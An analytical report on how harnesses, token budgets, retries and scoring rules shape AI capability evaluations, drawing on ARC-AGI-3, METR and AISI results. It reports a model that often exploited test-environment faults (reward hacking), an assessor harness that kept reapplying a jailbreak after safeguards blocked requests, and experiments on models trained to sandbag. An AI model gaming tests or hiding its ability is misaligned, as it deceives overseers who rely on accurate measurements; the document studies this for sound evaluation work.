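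ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences within the adapter column may be little more than noise. The gap between the harnesses is too consistent and too large to be noise, at 35 points or more at all six effort levels. Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Effort hardly mattered in the adapter but mattered a lot in the standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its plans so often there.

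The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Among the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Higher effort also generally lowered the cost, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves, and it has to read the record again for each move. All twelve runs still cost more than $10,000, the maximum that ARC Prize's testing policy gives for any semi-private run.

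OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings, but not that the other models had run without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the wrong comparison. The like-for-like scores still show a very large improvement in one product generation.

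OpenAI then revised some of its launch figures. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found changes to five metrics, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. An earlier draft for journalists had given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from reporting one run to reporting the best of six. The page does say that its scores are the maximum at any effort. The switch added 1.3 points, far less than the effect of the harness. ARC Prize kept its figures but will now show labeled results from both harnesses.

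Later models showed the same pattern. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Argon therefore trails Astra by 20.5 points on the standard harness but by only 2.5 with an adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, at 81.2%. With adapters, the top models now score so close to 100% that the games barely distinguish them, which is a practical reason to keep the standard harness even if one thinks it unfair.

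### A missing feature or a different system

OpenAI argues that the standard harness withheld normal features of the product. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it recommends the same settings to every customer who builds on its API. ARC Prize's policy on human testers supports this argument more strongly than OpenAI's own reasons do. The policy says the foundation tries to test people and AI the same way, but the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next.

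The opposing case is that the adapter tests something other than the model. TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. That isn't very convincing because, as TNW itself notes, the adapter consists of documented features that come with the model. Parity is a more serious problem, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state it passes back and each developer builds its own version of these features, so a contest between adapters compares whole products. ARC Prize also has its own reason to withhold these features. It wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and it thinks such a system should manage with only its own notes.

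Astra's notes suggest that this is a real ability. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the next few moves in order. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser than those of other models. So the 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it must decide what to write down, and can be compared with other models' scores under the same restriction. The 99.9% score is evidence that Astra can solve nearly all of these games, in about as few moves as a person, when a customer uses the API as OpenAI recommends. Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize was right to publish them.

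The choice of harness is much easier when the test is for a capability threshold. If these had been hacking tasks with a threshold of 80%, Astra would have scored below it at every effort level with the standard harness and above it at every level with the adapter. The adapter is the better choice here because an attacker could turn on the same two settings.

OpenAI clearly influenced how ARC Prize tests its models. Chollet described "a lot of back and forth" between them, particularly about compaction. OpenAI criticised the harness in July, and by Astra's release there was a second harness, which raised the model's headline score by 37 points. I can be confident about the size of this effect only because the old harness stayed in use. ARC Prize also accepts money and API credits from AI companies, though it discloses them and says they give the companies no control over its methods.

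### Harnesses built for the task

Even with the developer's recommended settings, a model may score well below what it is capable of. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, changed the harness around OpenAI's Sol without changing the model itself. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

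Some of the team's 57-point lead over OpenAI's setup comes from the scoring. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. The team also reported its own scores, on games that anyone can study in advance. Neither is likely to account for most of the lead. Strands Agents claims a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but it makes a harness and has an interest in promoting it.

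A harness can also contain so much knowledge of particular tasks that a model's score with it is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Noqta describes an ARC Prize test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness tailored to certain public games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Chollet's rule against harnesses custom-made for the benchmark addresses this problem and makes sense for a test of general intelligence. It would be a poor rule for a test of dangerous abilities, because a serious attacker would build software specifically for breaking into networks. The assessor in such a test should also build a specialized harness, then check it on tasks its designers have not seen.

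### Codex as a floor

OpenAI reports the same effect of compaction from testing a more dangerous capability in its own model, GPT-5.5. The tests used OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long series of steps. GPT-5.5 performed better on them when the harness used compaction, and OpenAI concluded that testing without it would underestimate what some models can do.

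The Codex baseline that OpenAI asks assessors to run guards against such under-elicitation. The company calls it a "common floor", so assessors can still build something stronger. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a stronger, custom harness that preserved a successful jailbreak and reapplied it on later turns, even after the safeguards had blocked a request.

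However, OpenAI changes this baseline when it updates Codex. With Astra, the company made Codex faster at operating a computer and added the experimental note-keeping, which it planned to make the default for Astra within weeks. Two assessors who ran the baseline a month apart could have used materially different harnesses, so they should at least record the version and settings.

Codex can also include protections that affect the result. One of them, Auto-review, can refuse an action that the model tries to take. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of computer-use safety, where lower is better, adding it took Sol's score from 22.0% to 4.3%. Assessors should turn such protections off if they want to know how the model behaves by itself or the most that it can do. OpenAI left out the Codex protections when it compared misaligned behaviour across companies. It used a generic harness based on tools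 that both it and Anthropic offer, and called this the fair comparison.

Other companies' models can run successfully in Codex. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, with a single graphics card and nine hours of computing. But Frieder also compressed the model, rewrote parts of the software that served it, gave it files for storing confirmed rules, and trained it further for one of the selected entries. The result therefore doesn't show that an assessor who ran a rival's model in Codex without such changes would get its best performance.

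### When the assessor's own harness falls short

Refusing the developer's harness does not make a test neutral. ARC Prize had no stake in a low score for Sol and still produced one that understated what the model could do. Harnesses also have ordinary software faults. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that developers and users had reported across 57 evaluation harnesses. Most concerned things like missing features and thin documentation, and only 8.3% concerned scoring errors. These are reports rather than confirmed defects, so they don't give an error rate. But only 13 of the 57 harnesses quantified the uncertainty in their scores, and only five could warn users when a score dropped between runs. A fault that lowers a score by a few points may go unnoticed, especially if the assessor expected a mediocre model.

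The risk of mistaking a harness fault for a weak model is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the assessor can complete the test without speaking to the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in this position when it tests Chinese open-weight models. A low score could reflect a weak model or a harness that discards something the model relies on. A government has less reason than the developer to look for a harness fault when fixing it would improve a foreign competitor's result.

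An assessor can check for this by running the model both in the assessor's own harness and in the one the developer recommends, as ARC Prize did with Astra. If the model scores much higher in the developer's harness, that is a reason to distrust the lower score as an estimate of its ability. But the check is expensive. At retail prices, one pair of Astra runs at maximum effort cost about $43,000, slightly more than the sum that had put ARC Prize off retesting six older models.

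## Budgets, repeated attempts and scoring rules

Even in a good harness, a model can fail because the test stops too early. An assessor can limit the tokens, turns, hours or dollars spent on each run, and decides how many times the model may start again from scratch. A turn limit disadvantages a model that works in many small steps, while a token limit disadvantages one that produces long reasoning before each command.

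Token totals grow quickly because they normally include the record that an agent rereads at every turn. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) converted the usual limits of several public benchmarks into tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a turn. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens. The number of tokens a model can use within a time limit depends on the speed of the developer's servers, so at half the speed it would get through about half as many.

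### Many cheap attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all of $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Someone who keeps trying until the model succeeds needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If each attempt costs $c$, the expected cost per success is $c/p$.

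At a success rate of 2% and $10 an attempt, the numbers are as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $10 |
| 10 | 18% | $100 |
| 50 | 64% | $500 |
| 100 | 87% | $1,000 |
| 200 | 98% | $2,000 |

A success costs $500 on average, but an attacker who has only $500 still has a 36% chance of ending up with nothing.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, proposes reporting the average cost per success alongside the success rate and gives two real cases. A leading model solved a challenge about a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run, so a success cost about $224. Many criminals could afford that, so a model that succeeds only 1.7% of the time could still be useful to them. An assessor who allowed only five attempts would have had a 92% chance of seeing no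 success. A harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, had a success rate of 4.16% and cost $965 per success.

Irregular also wants assessors to report how much they spent on a task the model never solved. Fifty failures at $10 each are compatible with a success rate as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a success would cost about $170 on average, so $500 of failures doesn't show that the task is out of reach.

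Attempts are often not independent, so the formula must be used with care. One common mistake is to apply it to an average over many tasks. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each mixed task on each attempt, its average success rate across all the tasks would be 50%, and the formula would predict that six attempts solve 98% of them. The true figure would be 66%, because extra attempts don't help on the tasks that the model never solves.

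Attempts at a single task can also fail together. A missing tool or a hosting fault can ruin all fifty runs. In a real attack, the first failure may alert the defenders, who then close the way in. Irregular therefore recommends its measure for cases where attackers try many targets and can retry without consequence. It says the measure is much less suited to a state's attack on one well-guarded system.

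Dependence between attempts can also help the model, if it remembers what it has already tried. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic in a test of hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it would be generous in a test of medical advice.

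### Why a rising curve has no ceiling

AISI studies token budgets by giving a model far more tokens than usual and recording the token count at which each run first succeeds. It then plots the share of runs that had succeeded by each count. A single long run can therefore show which smaller budgets would have ended the run before it succeeded.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, used a limit of 50 million tokens on private hacking tasks, with compaction switched on. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones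 did.

McFadyen and colleagues then looked beyond hacking, running six models on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, in the same simple harness. The gains below are from raising the usual published budget to a much larger one, averaged across models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
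|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in programming are small mainly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. More tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack.

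The largest reported effect comes from AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network in which the attacker starts with some access. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have found that no model could do it. With a limit of up to 100 million, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts.

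If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, some of the unfinished runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at the full budget $B$, and $g$ is the gain that a tenfold increase in budget would bring at the current rate. If the score went from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, $g$ would be about 10 points. A value of $g$ below 1 point counts as a plateau. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, $g$ was still above 1 point for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

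A plateau is better evidence of a limit, but only for the harness that produced it, because bad compaction or a hidden time limit can also flatten a curve. The scoring rule also affects these curves, which credit a model with its best answer so far even if it later replaces that answer with a worse one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

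### Time horizons

Many assessors now summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model would succeed with a stated probability. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In its usual form the curve is

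$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to be more reliable.

AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a human takes to do it, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon.

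The best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours on AISI's hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government required extra safeguards at 8 hours, the choice of budget alone would decide whether they applied. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. Among models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

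The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one because it seems to lie beyond the length of any task AISI had tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a little earlier, reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. According to the same paper, AISI chose the low limit deliberately, because without it the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models over time but poor for finding out how dangerous the latest model is, since AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do.

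Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

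### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose ARC-AGI-3 score later tripled with two changed settings. Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. Its estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted these runs.

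| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. Counting them as successes presumably left too few failures to show where the model's ability ended, so the curve extended far beyond the longest tasks. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, which rules out two of the three estimates and much of the interval around the third.

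METR rightly said it did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Each depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Counting a rule-breaking run as a failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, but it may just have taken the easier route. Counting it as a success assumes that finding a loophole is as good as doing the work. Discarding it assumes that Sol broke the rules as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Counting these runs as failures is sensible for routine use because it doesn't reward exploits, but it may badly understate the ability of a model like Sol.

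In a test for whether a model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities, marking doubtful runs as failures makes the model look safer, which is the result a developer would want. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained Sol to break rules for this reason, and a record of cheating is bad publicity. But an assessor can't assume that a strict scoring rule is also a cautious one.

After the independent measurement failed, METR based its conclusion about risk on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be correct, but part of the evidence came from the model's developer. OpenAI had also supplied a guide to setting up the harness and had to approve METR's text.

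Earlier models had caused smaller problems of the same kind. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that came from reward hacking. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's CAISI searched the center's old test records and found few successes due to cheating. These successes made up at least 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks and at least 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark, though the search may have missed others.

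Hamin and Edelman advise assessors to read the records of runs, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Stating the rules may change the model's behaviour as well as the score, since METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. Repairing the disputed tasks and rerunning them would be better than arguing about how to count the old runs, though it takes time and money. The difficulty has not gone away since June. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

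### Who pays for the tokens

A single long run is inexpensive despite the large number of tokens it can use. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's later analysis five times would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government institute can easily afford.

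Other tests cost much more. METR's standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, and ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $43,000. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. If success keeps rising by a fixed amount each time the budget doubles, an assessor may have to pay for several more doublings to see where the curve flattens.

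Developers sometimes subsidise this work, as OpenAI says it does. Suppose a developer gives an assessor $1,000 in credits for the 71 hacking tasks. At $10 a run, this buys 100 runs, enough to try every task once or 20 tasks five times. The assessor could also cut the token limit to fit in more runs. One attempt per task would miss many rare successes, and a lower token limit would miss those that come late in a run. The developer would have strongly influenced the result without giving any instructions on how to run the test, and might have been thinking only of its own costs.

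Rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, have a similar effect even when the assessor has plenty of money. Five runs of all 71 tasks could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, which would take more than 12 days at a million tokens a minute. METR says that its 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. An assessor with three weeks of access and a tight rate limit would have no time to repair a faulty task and run it again.

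The assessor could avoid depending on credits by paying full price, but only the developer can raise a rate limit on an unreleased model. Methods that use fewer tokens would help with both problems. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to predict performance at high budgets from shorter runs. Until such methods work, a report that gives a token limit should also explain why the test stopped there. A safety official can learn something useful about the risk if the limit matches what a plausible attacker could spend, but not if it only marks where the credits ran out.

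## Elicitation guidance: relying on the developer's knowledge of its own model

A developer usually knows whether its model depends on compaction and how large a budget the model can use effectively. It also knows which tools the model was trained with, which prompts its own engineers rely on, and how the model scored in internal tests. Assessors get some of this knowledge through elicitation guidance and have to work out the rest themselves.

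Charnock and colleagues report that outside assessors typically get days rather than weeks to test a model, and that they often cannot verify the limited information they receive about it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More time would not always be enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that developers have begun to use more computing power to optimise models for particular closed-source harnesses. A model may therefore fail in a capable open-source harness but succeed in a proprietary one that outsiders can't inspect.

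### Which failures would a better setup fix?

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for an assessor in this position. They were meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after moderate further work on its setup, without the assessor having to do all of that work. The assessor first makes basic improvements, then reads the records of failed runs and sorts the failures into three types.

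| Type of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly any task | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after honest attempts to fix it on practice tasks |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |

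Part of the sorting concerns the model's bad habits. A habit is spurious if an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model consistently errs in the same direction. Always assuming a task is easier than it is would qualify, but a model that sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it probably lacks judgment.

Counting spurious failures as successes means the assessor doesn't need to know how to fix them, only to be confident that an easy fix exists. But that confidence often depends on knowing the model. METR's examples of real failures include trouble using information from earlier in a task and difficulty compressing the record of a long task. Classifying these as real failures was reasonable for the models of 2024. By 2026, OpenAI could greatly reduce both problems for GPT-5.6 Sol by switching on two settings, and an assessor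 who didn't know about the settings could easily have recorded these failures as a real limit of the model.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using this method. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reports that when METR tested OpenAI's o1 models later that year, it had far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. METR expected its results to be underestimates because the agents had limited computing time and its staff had little time to improve the harness. It had about ten days with an early o1 model, which was too little time to put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the harness had already brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

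### What OpenAI told METR

By November 2025, when METR tested OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a more formal way of asking for help. It sent OpenAI a "Developer Assurances checklist" the day after it first got access to the model, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later. The left-hand column below paraphrases METR's published summary of the answers most relevant to elicitation. The right-hand column lists records or access that would let an outsider check those answers.

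| OpenAI's assertion | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Training records, or permission to train the model further |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records |
| The abilities METR measured fit the trend expected from the growth in training compute | Compute figures and internal forecasts |
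| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results | Internal test results |
| OpenAI has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | The harnesses and prompts that its own staff use |

METR did not independently verify any of these statements. It assumed they were true for the purposes of its assessment and told readers so.

The last assertion matters most for elicitation, but it covers only drastic improvements. A technique that raised scores by a tenth would probably not count as drastic, but several such techniques together could take a model past a capability threshold. The assertion also covers only what OpenAI knew. If its staff had never tried the model on tasks like METR's, the company could truthfully say it had nothing to share.

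On 12 November, OpenAI volunteered that a bug might have affected the version under test, and told METR that it should ideally run its tests again. An outsider would have struggled to tell the effects of such a bug from those of a weak model. METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that date, and sent OpenAI a draft only two days after the warning.

In June 2026, OpenAI supplied more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors", updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier risk assessment, and information about incidents inside the company. METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed.

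The raw reasoning is particularly useful because an assessor can use it to check some of the developer's guidance. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit on the model's ability. If a model reasons its way to the right command and then formats it wrongly, the assessor can see that the harness needs fixing, whatever the developer's guide recommends.

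Anthropic has gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. With such access, an assessor might be able to see which tools the staff use instead of relying on a guide to them.

### How guidance goes wrong

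A developer might know that its model does much better with a certain tool and not tell the assessor, perhaps because the tool is a trade secret or because the developer would prefer a low score. The assessor would then accurately report a result that understates what the model can do. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but such a decision would not appear there.

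A developer acting in good faith can also give guidance that is incomplete or suited to the wrong tasks. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex harness and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's usual harness. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different workflows. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the usual one, though METR had put much less work into it. These comparisons were preliminary and used slightly different sets of tasks. METR may also not have set up Codex as OpenAI would have, a problem the later setup guide could help solve.

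The opposite mismatch occurs when a developer tunes its advice to well-known public benchmarks. A prompt that works well on familiar programming exercises may not help at all with an assessor's private hacking tasks, but its strong public scores would make it look trustworthy.

Finally, an assessor may trust good guidance too much and stop looking for better setups. The developer's guidance carries authority, and an assessor with five days left has every reason to follow it. If METR had relied on Codex alone in 2025, its headline estimate would have fallen by more than half. METR avoided this because it had its own well-developed harness, which a newer or smaller assessor might lack. OpenAI sensibly presents Codex as a minimum, but a rushed assessor can easily treat it as a recommendation. How often this happens is unknown, since assessors seldom report the setups they didn't try.

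### Signs of weak guidance

METR's 2024 guidelines include warning signs that an assessor can look for without knowing the developer's secrets. Success should fall steadily as tasks get harder, so a low success rate on easy tasks suggests a problem with the setup. A new model that follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than its predecessors also suggests a problem. If a model's scores on the same task vary erratically, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 over six runs, the harness may be crashing on some of them. A much higher score on the practice tasks than in the final test may mean that somebody tuned the setup too closely to the practice tasks.

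Assessors can also test the guidance by running the model in both the developer's setup and their own, as ARC Prize did with Astra. If the model performs better in the assessor's setup, as happened with METR's, the guidance is incomplete for those tasks. Equal performance is harder to interpret because both setups may lack the same feature.

These signs mostly reveal flawed guidance when it lowers performance unevenly. If a missing tool lowered performance smoothly, a little on short tasks and more on long ones, the results would match the pattern METR expects from a weaker model that was tested correctly. METR therefore suggested that the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that ideally another team later try to prove them wrong. This is a good test of the first team's work, but people may have been using the model for months by the time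 the second team has an answer.

### Experiments on recovering hidden ability

Researchers have tested more forceful methods on models whose true ability they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines an ability as hidden from an auditor if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the auditor doesn't know which. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a translation test. By this definition, a developer that withholds a crucial prompt hides an ability even if it has never tampered with the model.

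The researchers trained small models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the lost performance without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (training a model further on a limited set of examples). Using the password afterwards showed how much performance had been hidden. The main tests covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

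On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because each demonstration carries little information. The models never fully recovered their ability to explain errors. Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover performance on others. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, still recovered most of the ability, as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor.

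That proviso could become important because if a model can do something that no available expert can demonstrate, the assessor may not have good enough examples to train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or a better harness. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that training has suppressed, but the developer still needs to tell the assessor about compaction.

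The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators then tested whether people could tell which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on at least one test and three that were honest. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The blue team had to identify the two underperformers. It had the models' full weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is far more access than most outside assessors get.

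In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The percentages are the team's confidence that each model was underperforming.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
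|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than random guessing would get right on average. After the first phase it wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably led it to overstate its confidence, because winning required giving at least 90% to every underperforming model and no more than 50% to every honest one.

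Prompting misled the blue team the most. Some prompts that should have been irrelevant, including Bible verses, raised the scores of honest models as much as those of underperforming ones, and the team never found a principled way to distinguish suspicious gains from ordinary ones. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Yew was a small, honest model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team expected a large model to perform better, so it mistook Yew's weak performance for deliberate underperformance.

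Fine-tuning was much better at recovering a model's ability than at identifying which models were underperforming. Training on one correct demonstration from the same test raised Cedar above its full, password-unlocked performance. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on them. Later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training evidently did more than remove the underperformance. It also raised the honest Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points.

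This ambiguity matters less for a capability threshold, because an estimate of what the model can do with a little training should include Baobab's extra 10 points whether they came from concealment or ordinary under-elicitation. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any possible sandbagging. Assessors still need to be careful with tasks that a model can pass by copying. On noughts and crosses, a single demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves.

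The experiment is small, with one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round. Both underperforming models in the final game came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. The experiment is especially relevant here because the red team directly trained models to underperform, so the setup represents a dishonest developer better than it represents a model that underperforms on its own. The time limits are fairly realistic, since 240 person-hours would occupy four people for about a week and a half.

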